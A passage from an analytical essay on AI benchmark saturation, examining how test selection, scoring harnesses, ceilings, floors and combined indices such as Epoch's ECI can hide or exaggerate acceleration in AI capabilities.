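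The scoring rule makes this climb steeper. To penalise brute-force trial and error, ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result. A model that finishes a level with three times as many actions as the human gets 11%, one that needs one and a half times as many gets 44%, and one that matches the human gets 100%. A model could therefore gain 89 points without finishing any more levels, and the rule turns a steady improvement in efficiency into a sudden rise in the score.

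### How builders chose the tasks

Thirteen well-known tests give a rough record of how long tests have lasted since 2019. Four of them (HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Adversarial NLI and Humanity's Last Exam) used models to reject individual questions. Several others targeted the weaknesses of then-current models more loosely. SuperGLUE, for example, consists of eight language-understanding tasks intended to be too hard for the systems of 2019 but doable for most educated people.

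The ARC-AGI tests come from Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation. In ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles by hand to need only basic concepts, such as objects and counting, and didn't filter them against language models. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but left out puzzles that a brute-force search could solve. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set the difficulty by testing people, who solved all 135 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and general intelligence. A series built around tasks that people can do and models can't will start with low scores, even if nobody uses a model to filter out individual puzzles.

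FrontierMath consists of original problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, started with 50 research-level problems. Scientific American reported in 2025 that mathematicians at a meeting to write some of them could earn $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve. At least some Tier 4 problems therefore seem to have been selected because a model failed them.

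The other four tests involved little or no selection against models. MMLU draws on existing exam questions, and MATH on school competition problems. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions selected because experts answered them correctly and most skilled non-experts got them wrong, even with web access. For SWE-bench Verified, software developers removed unclear or unfair tasks from an older test, which made the test easier. GPT-4o scored 16% on the old version and 33.2% on the new one.

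### The record since 2019

Most of the launch dates below come from Ho and colleagues' list of benchmarks, and most of the launch scores come from the benchmarks' builders. The later scores mostly come from model developers, who don't all use the same settings, and newer models may have beaten some of these scores. Results for older tests also get scarcer as trackers switch to newer ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond among its legacy evaluations.

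| Test | Launch | Selected against models? | Best score at launch | Later top score | Time to about 90% of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | By task | About 70% | 90.3% (January 2021) | Under 6 months |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | By question | 47.3% | 95.3% (March 2023) | About 1 year |
| WinoGrande | July 2019 | By question | 79.1% | 91.2% (by 2022) | 10 months or less |
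| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | October 2019 | By question | About 44% | About 75% (2022) | More than 2 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | No | About 20% (2020 contest) | 97.5% (July 2026) | 5 to 6 years |
| MMLU | September 2020 | No | 43.9% | 92.3% (2024) | 2.5 years |
| MATH | March 2021 | No | 6.9% | 94.8% (September 2024) | 3.5 years |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | No | About 39% | 94.3% (February 2026) | About 13 months |
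| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | No | 33.2% | 80.9% (November 2025) | About 1 year, if the maximum is 84% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | By question | About 8% | 44.4% (February 2026) | More than 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Partly | Under 5% | 90.4% (July 2026) | 16 months or less |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Partly | About 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months or less |
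| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | By format | 0.37% | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) | 5 months, or not yet reached |

The last column depends on what counts as the maximum. For SuperGLUE, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it is human accuracy, which was 89.8%, 95.6% and 94% respectively. The times for HellaSwag and WinoGrande are based on *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which listed the best scores at the time as 85.6% and 84.6%.

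The maximum for MMLU and GPQA Diamond comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which fitted growth curves to the best scores over time and estimated ceilings of 94% and 92%, respectively. These estimates are rough because each curve rests on only seven or eight points. The same method gave HumanEval, a coding test, an impossible ceiling of 104%, and Google has since reported 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, above the estimated ceiling.

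SWE-bench Verified is the least certain entry. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 tasks, all of which models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole test, so a model that solves the tasks honestly might score no higher than around 84%. GPT-5 reached 74.9% in August 2025, about 90% of that maximum. Measured against 100%, the test had still not fallen by November 2025. Akhtar and colleagues use it as an example of a plateau caused by the test rather than the models.

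### Did tests selected against models fall faster?

Two of the four tests whose builders rejected individual questions, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, fell within about a year, while Adversarial NLI and Humanity's Last Exam did not. Four of the other nine tests also fell within about a year, which is nearly the same share, if we use the lower maximum score for SWE-bench Verified and the more generous test conditions for ARC-AGI-3. Without WinoGrande, the first group's share would be one in three, lower than that of the other nine.

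WinoGrande is weak evidence that selection shortens a test's life, because its best score at launch was 79.1%, only about five points short of 90% of human accuracy. HellaSwag is better evidence. Its builders filtered the questions with a single model, and its top score rose by 38 points in a year. The false gain on tests filtered this way can be 15 to 30 points, which would be a large part of that rise.

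Adversarial NLI is an exception to the pattern. Workers wrote its questions specifically to fool models, yet more than two years later the best score on the third round was still only about 75%. Doubtful labels may have held scores down. The reference models also got stronger from round to round, so fewer of the failures were specific to one weak model. ARC-AGI-1 is the opposite kind of exception, since nobody filtered its puzzles against language models and it outlasted every other test in the table.

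Selection could plausibly lead models to solve a test more quickly or more slowly overall, depending on which of two effects is larger. Later models gain some easy points at the start, but selection also removes the questions that models already find easy, so the remaining test is harder and takes longer to solve.

The study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues has more data, but its sample leans towards tests that lasted longer. They found that tests curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and suggest that adversarial design may help too. They are cautious about this because the kinds of test they compared differ in age. ARC-AGI, one of their examples of a test that had lasted, has since fallen. They included tests from developers' reports only if at least five reports had used them, so the sample probably omits tests that fell too quickly to become widely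 used.

Thirteen tests can't settle the question. They are famous, so they aren't a random sample, and two of the lifetimes in the selected group have no known end. Launch scores range from under 1% to 79%, and that alone could make one test last several times as long as another. On this evidence, selection could have shortened lifetimes somewhat, lengthened them somewhat, or made no difference.

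### When the test changes along the way

Some of the lifetimes, including FrontierMath's, are measured between scores that aren't fully comparable. Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. The launch score of about 5% is from the original set, while GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%, which QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), is from the corrected set.

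The correction makes little difference to low scores. A model that scored 5% on the original 50 problems solved two or three of them. Even if errors had made 42% of the problems impossible to get right, those two or three would be only about 9% of the valid ones. The correction could matter much more for high scores, because under the same assumption a perfect model would have scored 58% on the original set. This assumption is pessimistic because not every error makes a correct answer count as wrong. The 42% also isn't specific to Tier 4. Still, without the correction, progress on Tier 4 might have appeared to stall.

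GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. Its best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that rival developers can't use this proprietary layer.

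OpenAI had already raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. With reasoning retained and old context summarised, it scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are fair if developers report the settings and the cost, but that harnesses built with knowledge of the test are not. The distinction seems sensible, because in one trial a hand-made harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one.

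A chart that runs from 0.37% in March to 99.9% in September therefore reflects both better models and a better setup. It is fairer to compare models under roughly the same setup. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% without the extra features and from 38.3% to 99.9% with them. OpenAI ran one of those four tests itself, and the setups may not match exactly. Still, the score rose by about 55 points without the features and 62 with them, so the features can't explain most of the rise between these two models, although the test had fallen by September only when they were used.

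### Do shorter lifetimes show acceleration?

Tests seem to be falling sooner. Models took more than two years to reach 90% of the maximum on four of the table's seven tests released from 2019 to 2021. On the more generous readings, they took 16 months or less on five of the six tests released since 2023, all except Humanity's Last Exam.

Launch timing doesn't explain this, because the newer tests mostly started lower. MATH and FrontierMath Tier 4 are comparable because both contain mathematics problems and had similar launch scores, 6.9% and about 5%. Models took three and a half years to reach 94.8% on MATH, and at most 14 months to reach 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. With these numbers, the equation gives αv of about 1.6 a year for MATH and 5.7 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so the newer test fell about three and a half times as fast.

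If the two tests had the same slope, progress in mathematics would have sped up by that factor. But MATH has five levels of difficulty, some fairly easy, while Tier 4 contains only research-level problems. If their difficulty for a model varies less than in MATH, Tier 4's slope is higher and the speed-up is smaller. A difference this large probably reflects some real acceleration, but the slope could account for much of it, and the two tests alone are not enough to work out how much.

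Developers may also be getting better at aiming their training at new tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Claude Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private test of similar puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 result to stronger reasoning. The Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on, but the smaller gains fit the idea that publishing a test's format helps models master it sooner.

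Ho and colleagues warn against inferring acceleration from a run of saturated tests. Ordinary scores don't show the tests' relative difficulty or how sharply scores on each test rise as models improve, so seeing many tests saturate in quick succession "may thus be somewhat misleading". If three tests had difficulties of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the same scale, they would go from scoring 50% on the first test to 50% on the third in about four months, which could look like a sudden breakthrough. If the difficulties were 2.0, 2.55 and 3.1, it would take two years at the same rate of improvement.

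Builders have also been producing more tests. Of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, seven came out from 2020 to 2023 and 22 in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI prefers tests that models haven't yet solved, so its collection probably exaggerates the increase. But if builders release more tests each year, and the best models are within a year or two of solving most of them, more tests will fall each year even if capability grows at a constant speed.

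## Can tests aimed just beyond the best models, and dropped once solved, hide a speed-up?

A growing supply of tests can make steady progress look like acceleration. Real acceleration can also go unnoticed if each new test's chart looks much like the last one.

Such tests could hide a speed-up in four ways. A test's ceiling hides differences among the best models, and its floor hides progress before the first successes. If builders aim every new test at a low starting score, the charts all have the same shape. And sometimes nobody has a test at the level of the best models, so the latest progress goes unmeasured.

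### How well a test separates models

How precisely a score pins down a model's capability depends on how steep the test's curve is at that score. For each unit of capability, the score rises at a rate of

α × score × (1 − score)

The score a model gains per unit of capability is largest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards zero as the score nears 0% or 100%. The table shows how much a model has to improve to gain one percentage point on a test with a slope of 4, and how long that takes if capability grows by 0.55 units a year.

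| Rise in score | Capability needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.176 units | 4 months |
| 50% to 51% | 0.010 units | 1 week |
| 90% to 91% | 0.029 units | 3 weeks |
| 95% to 96% | 0.058 units | 6 weeks |
| 98% to 99% | 0.176 units | 4 months |

Small errors in the score therefore matter much more near 0% or 100%. If a change of prompt moves a score from 49% to 51%, the error is equivalent to about two weeks of progress, but if it moves the score from 97% to 99%, the error is equivalent to about six months.

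The same thing happens on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A fit using Epoch's public code converts a score of 50% on the private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 into an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% into 176, give or take 4. The range at 95% is 8 points wide, while only 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

This calculation exaggerates the problem because it assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level. When a model gets almost everything right, its score varies less by chance. Under the equal-noise assumption, the uncertainty about capability is about 13 times as large at a score of 98% as at 50%. If the only noise came from which questions happened to be on the test, it would be about 3.6 times as large.

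Test builders can trade precision for range. If they write 1,000 questions of similar difficulty, the test separates models near that level very well but hardly separates others. If they spread the same number of questions over twice the range of difficulty, the test stays useful for longer, but only half as many questions are near any one level. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*'s model, even a question at the right level separates the leading models less well if developers have already trained on similar ones.

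### Ties at the ceiling

Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 were saturated. On 14 of those, the saturation index was 0.9 or higher, which means the top five models' scores were almost indistinguishable. If one of those models is much better than the others, its score on such a test will hardly show it.

The share rose only from 43% for tests up to two years old to 55% for those more than five years old, and the trend across age groups wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers analysed all the tests' properties together, age and size predicted saturation most consistently, and larger tests were less saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller statistical error, so the same gap between models counts for more.

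The figure for young tests is the most relevant here. More than two in five tests released within the last two years could no longer separate the leading models, even though their builders presumably had recent models in mind.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in saturation between tests with public questions and tests with private ones. If leaked answers were the main reason for high scores, private tests should stay unsaturated for longer. The finding would suggest that models earn high scores through real ability, or at least through practice on similar tasks. But the sample had 56 public tests and only four private ones. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

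### Progress below the floor

On a test with a slope of 4, a model has to improve by 0.58 units to raise its expected score from 0.1% to 1%, which takes about a year at the average pace. The same improvement would take another model from 50% to 91%. If the test has 50 problems, each is worth 2 percentage points, so the first model would probably score zero at both the start and the end of that year.

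If the pace of progress doubled during the year, the scores would still be close to zero. The first successes would come about six months earlier, but observers might conclude that the test was easier than they had thought. How steeply the scores rise after that depends on how fast models are improving at that point, so observers wouldn't see the earlier speed-up in the rest of the chart either.

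In November 2026, METR researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The designs may have been much better than what models could have produced a year earlier, but a count of useful designs stays at zero until the first success. Giving partial credit would make smaller improvements detectable, if people can agree on what a half-useful evaluation looks like.

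### The same chart at twice the speed

Suppose builders release every test when the best model scores 8% on it and retire it at 90%. If the test has a slope of 4, the capability it covers between those two scores is

(ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.08/0.92)) / 4 = (2.20 + 2.44) / 4 = 1.16 units

The table compares three situations. The speeds are illustrative.

| Progress per year | Slope α | Range covered | Test's lifetime | Score after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
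|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 units | 4 | 1.16 units | 3.3 years | 26% | 59% | 85% |
| 0.70 units | 4 | 1.16 units | 1.7 years | 59% | Retired | Retired |
| 0.70 units | 2 | 2.32 units | 3.3 years | 26% | 59% | 85% |

In the second row, progress is twice as fast, but scores still start at 8% and end at 90%. The tests last half as long, which someone who looked only at launch and final scores would miss. In the third row, builders respond by making their tests twice as wide. The tests again last 3.3 years, and the scores in every year match those from before the speed-up.

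Test builders have good reason to cover a wider range of difficulty as models improve faster, because a test that took a year to build might otherwise be solved in three months. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, said on the organisation's podcast that he likes kinds of task that he can keep making harder. He developed MirrorCode, a joint project of Epoch and METR, with this in mind. A model gets a program's documentation and can run the program, but can't see its source code. It has to write a new program that behaves exactly the same way. The originals range from simple command-line tools to programs of roughly 100,000 lines.

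Wider tests would hide a speed-up completely only if builders widened them by exactly the right amount, which would be a coincidence. Test lifetimes also seem to have shortened since 2019, which wouldn't happen if wider tests fully offset faster progress. It is more likely that they offset part of it. If progress doubled in speed and tests became 1.5 times as wide, lifetimes would fall by only a quarter, and the speed-up would look much smaller than it was.

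Gaps between tests can also hide progress. Suppose the best models improve by a whole unit after builders retire one test and before they release the next. The builders aim the new test at the improved models, so scores on it start at 8% as usual.

Running both models on both tests might not reveal the missing progress. The old model would score about 0.2% on the new test, and the new model would score about 99.8% on the old one. If each test had 500 questions, these scores would be about one question away from 0% and 100%, so a single mistake in the answer key could hide the size of the improvement. To measure it properly, researchers need a test whose useful range includes both models.

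### When no test reaches the frontier

In May 2026, METR reported a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR thought the tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, but with so few long tasks, it's much harder to tell how large the difference is.

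Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours. If horizons double every four months, the best model eight months later will have a horizon of 64 hours. If they double every two months, its horizon will be 256 hours. METR's tasks would only show that both horizons are at least 16 hours.

Measurements near this ceiling can also make models look too capable. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, examined how its choices affected the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon at about 12 hours. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, and the estimate turned out to be quite sensitive:

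| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls from 12 to 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for errors in the estimated task lengths | Might fall by about 30%, with 0% to 60% possible |

The first result seems counterintuitive because solving more tasks lowers the time horizon. METR's fitted curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, fitting those failures flattens the curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

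The drop in the second row came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thought the scores were legitimate.

The correction in the third row is needed because of regression to the mean. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. With that much error, the tasks at the top of the list are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length, so models that solve them get too much credit.

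These errors mostly affect the strongest models, so they would make recent progress look faster. This is evidence against the idea that METR's chart understates a speed-up, at least up to the point where METR stops giving estimates.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, they added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But for about six months before that, METR's public chart couldn't reliably show whether frontier progress was speeding up.

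### The cost of harder tests

Companies use tests partly to put an upper bound on what a model can do. If a model fails every task a dangerous system would need to do, its developer has some grounds for releasing it. Once a model passes nearly every task, the test gives only a lower bound. For example, Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of METR's tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon went up to about 60 hours, five times the central estimate.

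Anthropic had a similar problem when Opus 4.6 reached the top of the scale on the company's own tests, which it had used to rule out a certain level of research ability in earlier models. The company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. They said no, but outsiders have less reason to trust a survey of a developer's employees than a test that the model failed.

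New tests could restore the upper bound, but they would be expensive. Timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. That could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. The GPQA science questions, released in 2023, cost around a hundred thousand dollars, which shocked many academics at the time. Long tasks also take months to write and check, and models keep improving in the meantime. Pessimists expect that by mid-2027, at the current rate of progress, no test from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models.

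*The Benchmark Ceiling* offers an economic explanation for why there may be too few hard tests. It argues that the cost of a useful question rises faster and faster as models improve, because few experts can write one. It also argues that an organisation building a good test receives only part of the benefit, so it spends less than would be best for society. The argument about underspending is a standard one about public goods, but the accelerating cost is assumed in the paper's model rather than measured. Its data on more than 1,000 professionals show that expert judgment is expensive to hire, but not how the cost of a test grows with model capability.

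Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, thinks the pessimism goes too far. He argues that even a test on which models score 100% at release is valuable, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a concrete result. MirrorCode was nearly such a test. Adamczewski had expected it to be very hard, but models could already do many of the early tasks before release. The largest program models had definitely reproduced was about 16,000 lines long. He guessed that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to do the same without AI help, but stressed that this was speculative because nobody had timed people on the task.

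Burnham and Adamczewski also think builders can adapt. Burnham suggests releasing small trial versions early to find out whether a test is hard enough, instead of spending months on a polished one. Adamczewski guesses that AI tools roughly double his speed, and that more engineers would have sped up MirrorCode further. Both think higher costs are acceptable if the answers matter enough, and Burnham would compare those costs with AI companies' revenue. He says that as long as people can find a practical task that a model still fails after half a day of effort, someone can turn it into a benchmark.

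This is a good answer to the worry that testing will become impossible, but it only partly addresses upper bounds on what models can do. A safety case needs evidence of what models can't do, and a test they have already solved shows only that they are at least that capable. Burnham's point also matters for hidden progress, because if builders discard drafts that turn out to be too easy, the public never sees that models had improved faster than the builders expected.

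### Getting more from solved questions

Models that give the same correct answers may reach them in different ways, such as going straight to the solution or making several false starts first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether these differences predict performance on harder questions.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the capabilities of the next. They counted a question as saturated if the three best earlier models had all answered it correctly. A language model judge then compared transcripts, the full records of how two models had solved a saturated question. All the solutions it compared were correct, so it couldn't simply count mistakes. The researchers used these comparisons to predict each new model's capability, then checked the prediction against the model's results on the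 remaining, harder questions.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The baseline was easy to beat, however, because it assumed that each new model was exactly as good as the average model from the previous half-year. The improvement was also uneven across subjects:

| Subject | Baseline error | Error with pairwise judging | Statistically significant? |
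|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | No |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | No |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | Yes |

The method did badly on early 2025, when the first models that reason at length before answering entered the comparison. In mathematics, it underestimated the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, compared with a typical error of about half a unit in the main experiment. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the average squared error by only about half.

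This weakness matters for anyone looking for a hidden speed-up. The judge seems able to recognise a model that is better in a familiar way, but it missed much of a sudden improvement that came from a new kind of training. Companies also usually keep their models' reasoning private, and without that reasoning, errors in coding, science and cybersecurity were more than three times as large. Even so, the method beat the baseline on all six closed models the researchers tested on coding.

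### Hidden level and hidden acceleration

If every score is off by the same amount, the scores still show how fast models are improving. An error can hide an acceleration only if it grows as models improve, as it does once they pass the highest level a test can measure. Suppose capability rises from 100 to 110 to 120, then speeds up and reaches 135 and 150, but no test can measure above 130. The scores would be 100, 110, 120, 130 and 130, so progress would appear to stop when it had sped up.

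A hidden difference in models' level of ability is fairly easy to demonstrate. Two models that tie on an old test might score 20% and 60% on a harder one, or a test developer might find that models can already solve most of a test meant to challenge them.

Measuring speed requires results from two dates, but detecting acceleration requires at least three. The models from all those dates have to take the same test, and none can score at its floor or ceiling. A test with a slope of 4 covers only about two years of progress at the average pace, so researchers need either a test with a much wider range of difficulty or several overlapping tests placed on a common scale.

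METR extended its set of tasks in January 2026 and measured models again. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with either the original or the extended set. The added tasks therefore didn't reveal faster progress over the whole period. But this is weak evidence about recent years, because an average over seven years can hide a late change, and both trend lines used the same estimates for the three oldest models.

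A steady doubling time for AI time horizons may hide a speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If time horizons kept doubling at the same rate after 30 minutes, models must have been improving faster on Fithian's difficulty scale than before.

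Public charts also leave out unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on an 11-week investigation that included several of them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

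The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in speed, could explain the results from the public models alone, but that results from the internal models rule this out. However, adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, so most of it was already visible without them. Outsiders can't fully check METR's wider conclusions about Anthropic because the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

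## Does combining many tests into one index remove the bias?

Researchers can track AI models beyond the range of any one test by combining results from tests of different difficulty. Ho and colleagues did this by fitting a single statistical model to a large set of scores, estimating together how capable each AI model is, how hard each test is, and how sharply scores on each test rise with capability. This corrects several distortions that affect individual tests, but it can't correct a bias that most of the tests share.

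### Fitting models and tests together

The data came from Epoch AI's public collection of benchmark results. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and gathers other results from outside sources, whose conditions vary. Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, leaving 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. Testing every model on every benchmark would give 6,802 scores, so about four in five are missing.

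The equation score = σ(α(C − D)) predicts a model's score on a test from the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D and slope α. The fitting program estimates these values by starting with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1, then adjusting them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

Scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would leave C − D, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling every C and D while halving every α would also leave the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore chose WinoGrande as an anchor and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 by hand. A model with a capability of 2 is then two units above the level at which it would score 50% on WinoGrande. Setting these two values leaves 253 unknowns, with about five scores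 for each.

The ECI uses the same method with continuously updated data and different units. Epoch AI placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 20 ECI points apart. They were 0.7 to 0.8 units apart on the original scale, depending on the version of Sonnet, so the average pace of 0.55 units a year is about 13 to 16 ECI points a year. Epoch AI requires at least four results before it gives a model a score. It also refits everything when it adds results, so an old model's ECI can change even without new tests of that model.

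### What overlapping tests correct

Suppose four models come out one after another. Model A takes only an older test, model D takes only a newer one, and models B and C take both.

| Model | Score on older test | Log-odds | Score on newer test | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | −1 | Not tested | |
| B | 73% | 1 | 12% | −2 |
| C | 88% | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| D | Not tested | | 88% | 2 |

The log-odds are ln(score/(1 − score)), which equals α(C − D) in the equation. If the older test has a slope of 4, model B is 2/4 = 0.5 units better than model A, and model C is 0.25 units better than model B. The same improvement from model B to model C raised the log-odds by 2 on the newer test instead of 1, so the newer test's slope must be twice as large, or 8. Model D is therefore 2/8 = 0.25 units better than model C, and one unit better than model A, although models A and D have no test in common.

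The combined scale shows gains of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 units, so progress per release slowed. Someone who saw only the newer test, where scores jumped from 12% to 88% in two releases, might conclude that progress had sped up. The models that took both tests make it possible to tell a steep test from fast progress.

The method handles several other problems in the same way. If builders release a test just before models master it, the fit gives that test a difficulty close to the frontier, so mastering it quickly doesn't by itself raise any model's estimated capability. Mastering many similar tests in one year doesn't look like a breakthrough either. If builders respond to faster progress with wider tests, the fit gives those tests lower slopes, so the index can still show a speed-up that the individual charts hide.

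This depends on enough models scoring in the useful range of both tests. If B and C had scored 99% on the older test, one or two questions could have greatly changed the newer test's estimated slope.

The combined scale seems to hold more information than most single tests. When Ho and colleagues used it to predict the logarithm of models' time horizons, it explained 85% of the variation. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to try this, the median was 62%.

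### How selection gets into the index

Epoch AI prefers unsaturated and widely used tests, so its choice of tests still depends on how current models perform and on what developers like to run. For the ECI, it added older benchmarks to cover a wider range of difficulty. This makes the collection less dependent on tests near the frontier, but the added scores come from developers' own reports.

The number of benchmarks in each subject also matters, because the fit treats each benchmark as a separate item. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any questions. They think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Developers seem to have a similar preference. Baack and colleagues classify 10 of the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025 as at least partly testing mathematics. If models improve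 faster at mathematics than at other things, an index with this mix will rise faster than a more balanced one.

The fit probably overestimates the difficulty of new tests at first. The first model to do well on a new test could then get too much credit, until more models take the test and a later fit lowers the difficulty estimate.

Developers also influence the index by choosing which results to publish. The tenth most frequently highlighted benchmark appeared in only 24.5% of the 2025 announcements that Baack and colleagues analysed, and the fifteenth in 16%. An index needs several models' results on the same tests, so when companies highlight different benchmarks, it has fewer shared results for comparing their models. During the year, developers highlighted mathematics, coding and general knowledge less often, and increasingly featured tests in which a model plans and carries out tasks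 with software tools.

That study covers only announcements, but Epoch also takes developers' scores from technical reports and model cards, which may list more tests. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the companies' selection reaches the ECI.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index for AI services using 4,605 scores from Epoch's collection. Developers supplied 26% of the scores, Epoch 23% and independent leaderboards 34%, while the rest had no clear source. Zhu linked older and newer models through ten benchmarks on which both groups had been tested. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on those ten, compared with 19% on the others, so their choices about which scores to report matter most where Zhu's scale links one period to another. The ECI doesn't use a fixed set of linking tests, but it draws on much of the same data.

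Suppose a developer runs eight tests, which separately would put its model at 1.85, 1.90, 1.95, 1.98, 2.02, 2.05, 2.10 and 2.15. The average is 2.00, but if the developer publishes only the best four, it rises to 2.08, equivalent to nearly two extra months of progress. Such selection makes progress look faster than it is only if developers become more selective over time.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results. Its own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce this problem because they report bad scores as well as good ones.

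### What the robustness tests can detect

To check whether their results depended on a few particular benchmarks, Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time dropping a random share of the tests, and measured the speed of progress at the frontier. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark as the anchor also made little difference.

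The choice of period mattered more. The main trend uses data from 2023 onwards, and including earlier results lowered the estimated speed to 0.42 units a year. The earlier results are sparse, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better, but its 95% confidence interval (0.37 to 0.46) barely overlaps with the main estimate's.

Random dropping is a good way to check whether one or two odd tests drive the trend. It can't reveal a bias that all the tests share, because every random selection has the same bias. It can also miss a bias shared only by newer tests. Suppose every test released since 2024 exaggerated models' gains by 50% compared with older tests, and the fitted slopes didn't account for this. Most random selections would contain a similar mix of old and new tests, so nearly all of them would show the same false acceleration.

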